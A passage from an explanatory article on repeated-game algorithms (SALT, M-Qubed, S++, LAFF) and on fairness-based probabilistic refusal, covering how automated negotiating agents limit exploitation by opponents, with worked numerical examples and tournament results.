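5. If the new value is at or below the security level, the agent plays its safe action until the next reset. Otherwise it goes back to satisficing.

High resets make the agent search again for something better, so a poor starting threshold does no lasting harm. Resets to the security level protect the agent from pumping. In the first pumping game with λ = 0.99, SALT would record a payoff of about 1.87 per round for resets that led back into the pumping cycle and at least 2 for resets to the safe action. It would therefore learn to choose the safe action.

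The security theorem holds against every opponent in any repeated game with a fixed list of actions and payoffs. It rests on three assumptions. First, any reset value that leads to exploitation must have an estimated worth below the security level. Second, the agent must reset to the security level or lower at least once. Third, the chance that it picks a value whose estimate is not close to the highest must shrink to zero. Playing safe earns at least the security level, so its estimate eventually exceeds that of any value that leads to exploitation, and the agent then almost always plays safe.

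An opponent could try to mislead the agent by behaving well during the observation period. If the opponent always plays a in the pumping game during this period, the agent's other action, A, appears to guarantee a payoff of 4. But SALT keeps updating its estimates, so it corrects the mistake after the first payoff of −9.

SALT's slowness is a bigger problem. With settings inside the ranges that Crandall and Goodrich tested, it would need about 400 resets before it was 13 times as likely to pick the safe value as a value with a record of 1.87. Resets become rarer over time, so 400 of them would take at least 88,000 rounds. Two programs negotiating once a minute would need about two months to play that many.

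### How SALT performed

The guarantee is also weaker than it could be, because SALT bases it only on single actions. In matching pennies, where the winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1, any fixed action could lose every time. SALT's guarantee is therefore −1, although an agent that chose at random would average 0.

This matters in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Crandall and Goodrich ran 50 random zero-sum games with five actions per player and payoffs between −8 and 8. SALT beat Q-learning and did slightly better than the original satisficing algorithm, but it lost narrowly to WoLF-PHC and to Exp3, a no-regret learner. Both can learn to randomize. Crandall and Goodrich accept that many other algorithms are better choices when a game is known to be purely competitive.

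SALT did much better in social dilemmas. In the budget-splitting game with three players and three choices each, full cooperation pays 1. The original algorithm averaged about 0.85, partly because its agents finished observing at different times and so didn't all start with high thresholds. SALT agents learned to reset their thresholds high enough to reach full cooperation. WoLF-PHC and Exp3, like Q-learning, mostly learn to contribute nothing. SALT's payoffs fell sharply as the number of players grew, unless the agents took longer to settle on a favourite reset value.

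Crandall and Goodrich also simulated populations in which the more successful algorithms spread. SALT took over in random games, where neither pure conflict nor pure cooperation is likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the original satisficing algorithm ended up with 84 per cent of the population and SALT with 16 per cent, because SALT's occasional resets slightly reduced its payoffs. In Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, Q-learning took over completely.

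### M-Qubed

An agent with more information can limit its losses more directly. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes in detail one such agent, M-Qubed, which knows its own payoff for every combination of actions and sees what the other players do, but doesn't know their payoffs. It estimates the long-term value of each action given what happened in the previous round. Its estimates start high so that it tries cooperation, which is risky but potentially rewarding.

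M-Qubed also keeps a running total of how far its payoffs have fallen behind its security level. If this shortfall reaches a set limit L, it switches permanently to its safe strategy, which can be a random mixture of actions. With a security level of v, its expected average payoff after t rounds is therefore at least v − (L + v)/t. For example, if an outside buyer guarantees the agent 3 units a round and L is 100, the minimum is about 2.90 after 1,000 rounds and 2.99 after 10,000. SALT's theorem gives no such minimum for a game of limited length.

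The 2011 paper tests this in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always knows M-Qubed's current strategy. M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first, but its average payoff reached the security level of 0.5 after about 3,500 rounds.

In a tournament of 17 algorithms over 12 games, with 300,000 rounds per match and payoffs between 0 and 1, M-Qubed had the highest average, 0.616, followed by a standard reinforcement learner with 0.600. M-Qubed did badly in games that reward stubbornness, coming 10th in Battle of the Sexes and eighth in chicken, with 0.763. The original satisficing algorithm came first in chicken with 0.920, more than the 0.84 that each player gets if both give way. But it came 15th of 16 in random games where the two players' payoffs add up to the same total, while M-Qubed came first.

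A low limit L caps the loss but leaves less time to establish cooperation, and a run of bad luck could push M-Qubed permanently into safe play when something better was available. An opponent who wants to hurt the agent could cause this deliberately.

### S++ and disappointment

S++, the algorithm that tried to bully its partner in the earlier chicken experiment, uses a threshold to choose among whole strategies, as *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) explains. Some strategies propose an outcome and punish the other player for departing from it. Others go along with an outcome the other player seems to want, play the best reply to its past behaviour, or play safe.

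S++ calculates the highest payoff it can reasonably expect from each strategy, which Crandall calls the strategy's potential. The threshold starts at the highest potential and then follows the payoffs S++ receives, with λ = 0.99. S++ can choose only strategies whose potential meets the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, a strategy that enforces cooperation has a potential of 0.6, and one that enforces taking turns defecting has a potential of 0.5. S++ won't try the second until the threshold has fallen to 0.5. This keeps S++ from constantly switching strategies, which would make it hard for a partner to adapt.

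The table compares the three algorithms.

| Algorithm | What it must know | When it plays safe | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | Its own actions and payoffs | After a reset to the security level or lower, until the next reset | The best single action's worst payoff |
| M-Qubed | Its own payoff table and everyone's actions | When nothing else looks better, and permanently once its shortfall reaches L | The best random mixture's worst average |
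| S++ | Both players' payoff tables and actions | Permanently once its shortfall exceeds 100 | The best random mixture's worst average |

The limit of 100 for S++ is large, since payoffs range from 0 to 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, the security level is 0.2, so S++ can fall behind by at most 0.2 per round and would take at least 500 rounds to reach the limit. All three guarantees apply to the average over the whole game. In a game with a security level of 2, an opponent that lets the agent earn 3 per round for 1,000 rounds can then hold the agent to 1 for another 1,000 before the average drops to 2.

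Crandall judges these algorithms by *disappointment*, which is what the agent would have earned by following its best available strategy from the start, minus what it actually earned. Regret is similar but assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves anyway, whereas disappointment accounts for how the opponent would have responded.

Regret and disappointment can rank the same two strategies in opposite order. Suppose the agent plays 20 rounds of this prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A lone defector gets 1, a lone cooperator gets 0, and each player gets 0.2 if both defect. An agent that always cooperates averages 0.6 per round. Its regret is 0.4, because defecting against the same 20 cooperative moves would have earned 1 per round. Its disappointment is 0, because tit-for-tat would have retaliated.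 An agent that always defects averages 0.24. Its regret is 0, but its disappointment is 0.36.

This is useful for judging a bargaining agent. In the divide-10 game, an opponent might offer 1 but switch permanently to 5 after 50 refusals. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that always accepts averages 1, while one that refuses the first 50 offers and then accepts averages 4.75. The first agent has no regret, because accepting 1 is better than refusing it, but its disappointment is 3.75.

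A tester can measure disappointment by replaying a game against a program. The agent can't calculate it during play, because it doesn't know how the opponent would have reacted to a different strategy. No algorithm can guarantee zero disappointment either. Crandall describes an opponent that cooperates for 100 rounds and then cooperates forever only if the agent's moves have matched a secret sequence. A strategy that happened to play that sequence and defected afterwards would get an average payoff of nearly 1. The agent has no way of finding the sequence in time and can guarantee itself only 0.2.

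### The 2014 tests

Crandall first tested four existing methods for choosing among strategies, with and without the potential-based filter and the other additions that turn the satisficing version into S++. Each version played 1,000-round matches in ten games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt. The 12 opponents were four fixed strategies (including Bully), four reinforcement learners, and the four original methods. The additions reduced every method's average disappointment to below 0.05.

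The tournament that followed had eight algorithms and 50 random games with three actions per player. Each algorithm played 50,000 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. Over the first 100 rounds, Godfather, which proposes an outcome close to the Nash bargaining solution and punishes departures from it, had the best average. S++ was slightly behind, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Over the first 1,000 rounds, S++ and another of the improved methods beat the other six algorithms, which included M-Qubed and Bully. By the last 1,000 rounds, M-Qubed had caught up with those two.

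Crandall then repeated the tournament with random errors in each algorithm's estimate of the other player's payoffs. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.30, which is large when payoffs range from 0 to 1. Godfather and Bully did much worse, but S++ was barely affected, because it compares many strategies and drops those that perform poorly. This is encouraging for an agent that can't check what its opponent says, but a lying opponent would choose errors that favour itself, and Crandall didn't test that.

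An agent can also have low disappointment without getting a fair share. Bully never gives way in chicken, so no strategy can average more than 0.33 against it. An agent that always gives way has no disappointment, but it gets less than half of the 0.84 it would get from mutual cooperation.

### Tests with people

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) compared 25 algorithms in a wide range of two-player games with two actions per player. S++ was the only one that ranked near the top on all six measures and at every game length. It was less impressive with human partners, cooperating with them about as often as people cooperated with each other, which wasn't very often.

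The researchers then built S#, a version of S++ that can exchange simple messages, such as proposals, threats and praise, at the start of each round. Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played three games against S# or each other without being told which they were playing. Messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Two copies of S# did better still. Once S# and its partner were cooperating, S# rarely stopped, and it usually did what it had said it would do. Many people broke agreements, and they usually earned less as a result.

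Those studies measured cooperation, so they provide little evidence of how S# would perform against a person trying to exploit it. Such a person might even benefit from S#'s tendency to keep cooperating after a few good rounds.

### What the guarantee is worth in the divide-10 game

None of these guarantees stops an opponent who waits. Because the security level is 0, M-Qubed and S++ would never record a shortfall, so their safety rules would never take effect.

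SALT may even learn to give in faster. Suppose the opponent always offers 1, λ is 0.99, and the agent refuses anything below its threshold. If the agent resets its threshold to 5 and the next reset comes 500 rounds later, it refuses 161 offers and accepts 339, for an average payoff of 0.68 per round. If it resets to 1 instead, it accepts every offer and averages 1. The agent will therefore learn from its records not to hold out. It would learn the opposite only if the opponent sometimes gave in to refusals, which a patient exploiter has good reason not to do.

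### A fixed floor

The simplest remedy is a floor below which the threshold can't fall. With a floor of 4, the update rule becomes "λα + (1 − λ)r or 4, whichever is larger". The opponent can then never get more than 6 in a round, however long it waits.

The next table shows the opponent's best lasting offer for different floors, with a starting threshold of 5, λ = 0.99, and δ = 0.9975 for both sides. The last two columns express each side's income as a constant number of units per round.

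| Floor | Opponent's best offer | Refusals first | Opponent's value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 92 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 51 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 23 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A floor of 4 more than doubles what the agent gets, but the opponent still does slightly better by waiting than with an even split. The floor works only if the opponent wants a deal. It doesn't raise the agent's security level, because the opponent can still offer 0 every round.

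The floor hurts the agent when the opponent really can't offer 4. Suppose the opponent spends 7 units a round to make the 10 available, so any offer above 3 would leave it with a loss. An agent with a floor of 4 will never reach a deal with it, although both sides would gain from a payment of 2. If such an opponent would have offered 3, the agent loses 3 units a round by having the floor. Against an opponent without these expenses, the agent gains 2 units a round because the floor raises the eventual offer from 2 to 4. Ignoring the waiting time, the floor is worth having if fewer than 40 per cent of opponents really can't offer 4. A designer who expects many of them could use a lower floor, or have the agent accept only some low offers, chosen at random, so that opponents who can offer more don't profit from making low offers.

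A floor set in units also needs adjusting when the total changes, since 4 units is a poor share of 20. The agent should keep its floor secret, because an opponent who knows the floor will offer exactly that amount. The language models in Liu's benchmark often revealed their clients' limits.

### Finding an outside option

A real alternative raises the agent's guaranteed payoff. With the outside buyer from earlier, the agent can get 3 units a round by refusing, and SALT, M-Qubed and S++ would all protect that amount. The agent's fair share under the Nash solution also rises, from 5 to 6.5, but the agent still needs a floor or some other defence to get more than 3.

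Looking for such a buyer also tests an opponent's claim that nobody else would pay more than 1. Suppose the agent thinks the claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that if it is false, each buyer the agent asks has a 30 per cent chance of offering 3. A single offer of 3 disproves the claim. If five buyers in a row refuse, its probability rises to about 86 per cent, and after ten refusals to about 97 per cent.

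Searching often costs little compared with what the agent could gain. If each enquiry costs 1 unit and 200 rounds remain, raising the agent's income from 1 to 3 units per round is worth 400 units, ignoring discounting. The first enquiry has a 15 per cent chance of success, so it is worth 60 units on average. The agent should keep asking until about 14 buyers have refused. Most of the language models in Microsoft's simulated market contacted only a few businesses, so a designer may have to require a minimum number of enquiries.

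The buyers must be independent of the opponent. An opponent who supplies the list of buyers, or poses as several of them, can make its claim look true. The agent should find buyers through a source the opponent doesn't control, and get a firm offer before it counts the alternative toward its security level.

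## Making unfair offers unprofitable

A fixed floor still gives opponents a reason to make low offers. With another defence, the agent accepts some of these offers but ensures that opponents earn no more by making them.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky suggested this approach in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his four-round prisoner's dilemma, the agent regards (12, 12) as fair, and mutual defection gives (8, 8). Suppose the opponent sincerely thinks (11, 13) is fair. (The payoffs allow the opponent only about 12.7 when the agent gets 11, but this doesn't affect the argument.) If the agent accepts, other opponents have a reason to adopt the same view, but if it refuses, both sides get 8.

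Yudkowsky proposes settling on something like (10, 11), which both sides prefer to (8, 8). The agent gets less than its fair share, but the opponent also gets less than the 12 that the agent considers fair, so the opponent hasn't benefited from its claim. The opponent can accept the result for the same reason, since the agent gets less than the 11 that the opponent considers fair.

As a general rule, an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than the agent considers fair. The agent could prepare a list of outcomes such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), each worse for both sides than the one before, and fall back to no deal if the list runs out. If the opponent does the same, the two should reach a compromise unless one has a very skewed idea of fairness.

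Yudkowsky adds that the agent must account for the opponent's other opportunities. Selling a buyer only half the usual quantity at an unfairly low price doesn't deter the buyer if they can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

### Refusing with the right probability

In one round of the divide-10 game, the agent can only accept or refuse, so it can't reduce the opponent's payoff by a small amount in that round, but it can lower the average payoff slightly by refusing at random.

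If the opponent offers x out of 10, it keeps 10 − x when the agent accepts and gets 0 otherwise. If the agent accepts with probability p, the opponent averages p(10 − x). This is less than the fair share of 5 when p is below 5/(10 − x), which makes the unfair offer unprofitable.

| Offer | Opponent's share | Accept with a chance just under | Agent's average | Units lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
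| 5 | 5 | always accept | 5.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 (83%) | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 7 | 5/7 (71%) | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 8 | 5/8 (63%) | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 9 | 5/9 (56%) | 0.56 | 4.44 |

*Probabilistic Negotiation* attributes this rule to Yudkowsky. A commenter on his 2013 post had come close to it by proposing to accept (11, 13) with 80 per cent probability. The opponent then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get from the fair deal. But an opponent who is indifferent between the two offers has no reason to avoid the unfair one. Another commenter described "pirates", agents that choose between options equally good for themselves by picking the one that is worse for the other side. The acceptance probability therefore has to be slightly below 80 per cent.

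People behave roughly this way. According to *Ultimatum Game*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, they almost always accept $5 out of $10 and reject smaller offers with increasing probability. The article suggests making the proposer's average payoff fall gently as its offers get lower. For example, the agent could reduce the opponent's average payoff from $5 by $0.10 for each dollar the offer falls below $5. It would then accept $4 with 81.7 per cent probability and $2 with 58.8 per cent probability, leaving the opponent with average payoffs of $4.90 and $4.70.

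Suppose the opponent gets b without a deal and y from its proposal, and the agent considers F the opponent's fair share. The limit is then (F − b)/(y − b). For the (9, 14) demand in the four-round example, this is (12 − 8)/(14 − 8), or two thirds.

This rule works against the patient opponent from earlier because the probabilities don't change with experience. An opponent who offers 2 for 1,000 rounds averages just under 5 a round in both the first hundred and the last hundred. The agent must calculate the probabilities from its fairness reference point, not from its threshold α. If it used α and α sank to 3, it would treat 7 as the opponent's fair share and always accept (3, 7).

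The agent must also limit itself to one random draw per deal. In the divide-10 game, a refusal destroys that round's units. If the units remained available, the opponent could repeat its offer of 2 until the agent accepted, which would happen within three attempts about 95 per cent of the time.

### What honest disagreement costs

Suppose two honest parties each think their own fair share is 6 of the 10 units. The proposer offers 4 and keeps 6. The responder thinks the proposer deserves only 4, so it accepts with a probability of at most 4/6. At 4/6, the proposer averages 4 units and the responder 2.67, and they lose a third of the surplus. They would have had 5 each if both had thought an even split was fair.

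The parties lose much less when their disagreement is small. If each thinks 5.1 is fair for itself, they lose about 4 per cent of the surplus, but if each thinks 7 is fair, they lose 57 per cent. If they refused every offer below what they consider their fair share, they would lose everything in all these cases. In Arbital's example, two parties would get nothing because one thinks $5 is fair and the other thinks $4.99 is.

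Commenters on Yudkowsky's post attribute a less wasteful solution to "Stuart". It gives each party the share that the other considers fair for it, so the two honest parties would get 4 each and lose 2 units instead of 3.3. In the four-round example, the result would be (11, 12). Neither side can raise its own payoff by claiming more, because its claim affects only what the other side gets.

But this also lets either side threaten to cut the other's payoff without reducing its own. Under Yudkowsky's version, anyone who makes a more selfish claim lowers their own payoff. Several commenters conclude that a very small penalty would be enough between agents that can read each other's code, and that larger penalties make sense when trust is lower. Another commenter suggests giving the leftover units to a third party, which avoids the waste, but secret bribes could undermine this.

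### Fair sets

Scott Garrabrant's formal version, *Cooperative Oracles*, picks an outcome that is Pareto efficient among those in every player's fair set, so that nobody feels exploited.

This works only if the players' fair sets overlap. Garrabrant therefore requires that, whatever the others do, each player has at least one response that keeps the outcome in its own fair set. These responses must also form a convex set (any mixture of two of them is acceptable too) and change without sudden jumps as the others' actions change. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome is in every player's fair set.

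His examples use a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 unit and gives the other player 2. Each player can cooperate with any probability. If both feel exploited whenever the other gets more, the fair sets overlap where both cooperate equally often. The best of these outcomes is full cooperation, which gives each player 1 unit.

In another example, each player thinks the fair outcome is for it to cooperate 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. Each will accept less than 1.1, but only if the other player's payoff also falls below 0.8, by 0.1 for every unit it gives up itself. The best outcome both consider fair gives each player u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), or about 0.77. If the penalty were 0.5 per unit, each would get only 0.5.

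A player with a very generous fair set has no protection. Garrabrant considers a player that always cooperates and thinks any outcome is fair as long as it cooperates. If the other player objects only when it gets less itself, the procedure may leave the cooperator with a payoff anywhere from 1 to −1, although mutual defection would give it 0. A player may also think it fair to exploit others, so designers can't assume that an agent built this way will treat its partners well.

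### Commitment, observability and the reference point

Once an opponent has offered 2, the agent gains more by accepting than by refusing. Refusing makes sense only as part of a policy that changes what opponents offer, so the agent must be unable to abandon the policy in a particular round. This constraint is easy to build into ordinary code, but probably harder to build into a language model that considers each offer afresh.

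An opponent may try to commit first by announcing that it will always offer 2. The agent should keep the same probabilities, because accepting more often would reward such announcements. Like the unbending strategies described earlier, this policy doesn't help against an opponent who never reacts. The agent then averages 1.25, instead of the 2 it would get by always accepting. The theory behind the policy is also informal, and Arbital notes that nobody has derived a solution from first principles.

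The policy deters only opponents who know about it. Yudkowsky assumes that the programs can read each other's code, but many opponents would have to learn from experience. Under the gentle version of the rule, an offer of 2 earns the opponent an average of 4.7 a round instead of 5. Since each round earns it either 8 or 0, the opponent would need about 700 rounds for this difference to reach twice the standard error. If the agent accepted only 30 per cent of the time, about eight rounds would be enough, but honest disagreements would lead to larger losses. Publishing the rule works better when opponents have reason to believe it.

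The largest problem is choosing the reference point. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of fairness and acknowledges that utilities have no natural common scale. If the true total is 12 units but the agent believes it is 10, the opponent can offer 5 and keep 7, and the agent will never refuse. Arbital also reports that people are far more likely to accept $2 when they know the experiment doesn't let the proposer offer more, so an adversary might do just as well by inventing such a limit.

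Refusing can also leave the agent below its security level. Take a version of chicken in which both players get 0.5 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. Taking turns gives each an average of 0.625. If the opponent never gives way, the agent can make that unprofitable by giving way just under 62.5 per cent of the time. But the agent then averages about 0.16, less than the 0.25 it could guarantee itself by always giving way. In the divide-10 game, however, refusing never takes the agent below its security level of 0.

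### How LAFF responds to exploitation

In *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) used this version of chicken to motivate an algorithm called LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"). LAFF is designed to adapt to as many opponents as possible without giving any of them a reason to exploit it. It is given both players' payoffs, which range from 0 to 1, and both players see a shared random signal that they can use to take turns. DiGiovanni and Tewari consider three classes of opponent.

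| Class | How the opponent behaves | What LAFF aims to earn |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on the last K rounds | The best available reply's payoff |
| Follower | Learns its best reply to LAFF, if that reply meets its own standard of fairness | The bargain that is best for LAFF, or the fair one if the follower insists on it |
| Adversarial | Does anything at all | Its security level |

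LAFF's fair solution is the egalitarian one, with gains measured from each player's security level. LAFF considers only bargains it can enforce, meaning the opponent would lose more over K rounds of punishment than it could gain by cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 5 and 0, an opponent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 units once, then loses 1 unit in each round of punishment. Two rounds would only cancel the gain, so K must be at least 3.

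LAFF works through six stages:

1. It learns the best reply to the opponent using a form of Q-learning.
2. It tries to lead the opponent to the enforceable bargain that is best for LAFF, and punishes departures from it.
3. It goes back to learning the best reply.
4. It leads the opponent towards the fair solution, with the shortest punishment that makes cheating unprofitable.
5. It tries the best reply again.
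6. It plays the safe strategy that guarantees its security level.

LAFF leaves a stage only when its average payoff falls clearly below a target. In the first two stages, the target is the payoff from its most favourable bargain. In the next two it is the fair payoff, and in the fifth it is LAFF's security level. The margin allowed for bad luck shrinks as a stage goes on.

Two further checks protect LAFF against exploitation. While learning a best reply, LAFF regularly compares its average payoff with a fairness threshold V set by the designer. If the average is below V even after allowing for the payoff lost while learning, LAFF enforces the fair solution whenever it would otherwise have followed the opponent. While playing safe, it checks the opponent's payoff instead, and if the opponent is getting more than its fair share, LAFF enforces the fair solution for the rest of the game.

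In chicken, suppose V is 0.625 and the opponent never gives way. An ordinary learner would always give way, leaving the opponent with 1. LAFF refuses to give way in half the rounds, which cuts the opponent's average to 0.5, less than the 0.625 it would have earned by taking turns. LAFF itself gets only 0.125, half of what it could guarantee itself. If the opponent instead copies LAFF's last move, LAFF learns the best reply, because an agent can earn at least 0.625 against such an opponent.

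LAFF also exploits opponents that yield to it. Against one that always plays the best reply to LAFF's past moves, it learns never to give way and earns a payoff close to 1. A designer who objects to this could remove the second stage, but LAFF would then earn less from followers who accept any bargain.

### What LAFF guarantees

DiGiovanni and Tewari define non-exploitability by the opponent's incentives. The definition covers any bounded-memory opponent whose rule keeps LAFF's earnings clearly below V even when LAFF plays its best reply, and who would get more than its fair share if LAFF played safe. LAFF is non-exploitable if no such opponent can keep its long-run average above its own fair share by any fixed amount. LAFF can meet this definition and still get less than its fair share against an opponent who persists anyway.

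They prove that LAFF meets this definition with high probability if the game has an enforceable fair solution. They also prove that its total shortfall against the targets in the table is of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. At 200,000 rounds, this averages about 0.017 a round, leaving out constants and a logarithm. But the constants can be large. In a game with two actions per player, LAFF may have to distinguish 64 situations if K is 1 and 16,384 if K is 3. Including these numbers raises the average to roughly 0.09 for K = 1 and 0.55 for K = 3. The 0.55 figure is too large to be much use when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

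The guarantee doesn't cover bounded-memory opponents against whom LAFF can't earn V, or adversarial opponents who would get about their fair share or more if LAFF played safe. These exclusions are unavoidable because LAFF can't both punish an exploiter and earn as much as possible from it.

The fairness threshold V has the same weakness as a floor. In the divide-10 game with simultaneous demands, a LAFF agent with V = 4 would eventually learn to accept 4 from an opponent who always demands 6. An opponent who knows V can therefore get one unit more than an even split.

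LAFF's guarantee covers one agent facing one opponent. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* shows that several learners can jointly remove an opponent's incentive to keep changing its play. Its algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the paper gives strong evidence that no fast method exists for games in general. Learners that share private random numbers can avoid this by acting as one player. A company could easily arrange this for its own agents, but competing firms may not trust each other enough, or the law may restrict what they share. Even with shared random numbers, the opponent's best fixed strategy might be to demand 9 of the 10 units, so the agents would still need a standard of fairness.

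### How LAFF performed

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 games of 200,000 rounds, with 50 runs for each pairing. In most games, LAFF's shortfall eventually levelled off, while Bully's kept growing when it played LAFF. But in three games, LAFF's shortfall also kept growing against a Q-learner and a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, neither of which was designed to exploit it. They think LAFF's tests for when to change stage may be hard to tune or may need longer games.

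They also ran a tournament with seven other algorithms. The table shows average payoffs across the games, combining each algorithm's results from both sides.

| Algorithm | Its payoff against Bully | Bully's payoff against it | Its payoff against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| M-Qubed | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| S++ | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| LAFF | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

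LAFF earns 0.11 to 0.14 less per round against Bully than the other three do, but it lowers Bully's payoff by about twice that. Of the eight algorithms in the tournament, LAFF was the best reply to itself, so a user who expected to meet LAFF would have had no reason to choose Bully. In simulations where successful algorithms spread, LAFF took over the population on average.

This is good evidence that resisting exploitation can benefit users when they choose their algorithms with the likely opponents in mind. But using Bully against a Q-learner was also stable, since neither user could gain by switching alone. If both users chose Bully in the hope of meeting a Q-learner, they would average only 0.46. The tournament had just eight algorithms, and none was designed to beat LAFF.

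LAFF sometimes punishes behaviour that nobody has an incentive to adopt. It reacts whenever its own payoff is unfairly low, even if the opponent is doing badly too. Yudkowsky's rule would let the agent accept such a result.

### Why no agent can adapt to everyone

DiGiovanni and Tewari illustrate the limits of adaptation with two opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. One always cooperates, and the other plays *grim trigger*, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Each player earns 3 a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. The best reply to the first opponent is therefore always to defect, earning 5 a round, while the best reply to the second is always to cooperate, earning 3.

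The agent can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a grim trigger opponent, which cooperates until the agent defects and then always defects, without defecting itself. Over 1,000 rounds, defecting once against grim trigger reduces the most the agent can earn from 3,000 to 2,003. If the agent never defects, it earns 3,000 against the unconditional cooperator instead of 5,000. No algorithm can therefore guarantee the best result against both.

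*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves more broadly that even an agent that only wants to cooperate has no learning algorithm that can reliably learn to do so with every possible adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. For example, one partner might open with an offer of 4 and permanently raise it to 5 only if the agent refuses the first offer. Another might open with the same offer, raise it to 5 if the agent accepts, and leave forever if it refuses. Whatever the agent does in the first round, it will permanently lose the cooperation of one of these partners.

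The result shows that no agent can cooperate with every possible partner, but real partners rarely behave so arbitrarily. The paper suggests looking for assumptions under which partners adapt rationally to the agent's behaviour. Designers should therefore state which partners their agent can cooperate with, and testers should be sceptical of any claim that it can cooperate with all of them.

### Opponents with a different principle

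Honest opponents who follow a different defensible principle are particularly hard to handle. Stastny and colleagues study a game in which the players earn nothing unless they choose the same action. One action gives payoffs of (4, 1), which has the higher total, and the other gives (2, 2), which is better for the worse-off player. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin gives (3, 1.5) on average, which has the largest Nash product.

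Agents trained separately on different principles cooperated much less in this game than agents trained together. Separately trained agents still cooperated in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where there was only one obvious way to cooperate.

LAFF would probably handle this disagreement badly. Suppose LAFF is the player who gets 1 from the first action, and the opponent always plays that action to maximize the total. The security levels are 1.33 for the opponent and 0.67 for LAFF, which makes the egalitarian solution (2.44, 1.78). If V is 1.78, LAFF will treat the opponent as an exploiter and play the first action only 22 per cent of the time. The opponent then averages 0.89 and LAFF 0.22, although they would have averaged 4 and 1 if LAFF had always played the first action too.

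Stastny and colleagues instead give the agent a list of acceptable principles. When the other player departs from the agent's current principle, the agent checks whether the moves fit another one on the list. If they do, it picks again at random from the list. It punishes only moves that fit none of the principles. In the matching game, cooperation failed only when the two players' lists had no principle in common. The method lets an inflexible opponent get its way, and it assumes that each player knows the other's true payoffs, which a dishonest opponent has reason to hide.

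A designer could combine the list with probabilistic refusal. In the matching game, the agent could accept (4, 1) just under 61 per cent of the time. The opponent would then average slightly less than the 2.44 it would get from the egalitarian solution, so it would gain nothing by pretending to hold a different principle. The agent would average 0.61, which is slightly below its security level but much better than 0.22.

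How often an agent should refuse low offers depends on how many of those offers are honest. Suppose some opponents who offer 4 in the divide-10 game sincerely think it is fair and will never offer more, while the rest would offer 5 if low offers weren't profitable. Compared with always accepting 4, an agent that uses probabilistic refusal loses 0.67 units a round against the honest opponents and gains 1 unit a round against the others, so the strategy is worthwhile if fewer than 60 per cent of these opponents are honest. An agent that always refuses 4 loses 4 units a round against an honest opponent, so outright refusal is worthwhile only if fewer than 20 per cent are honest.
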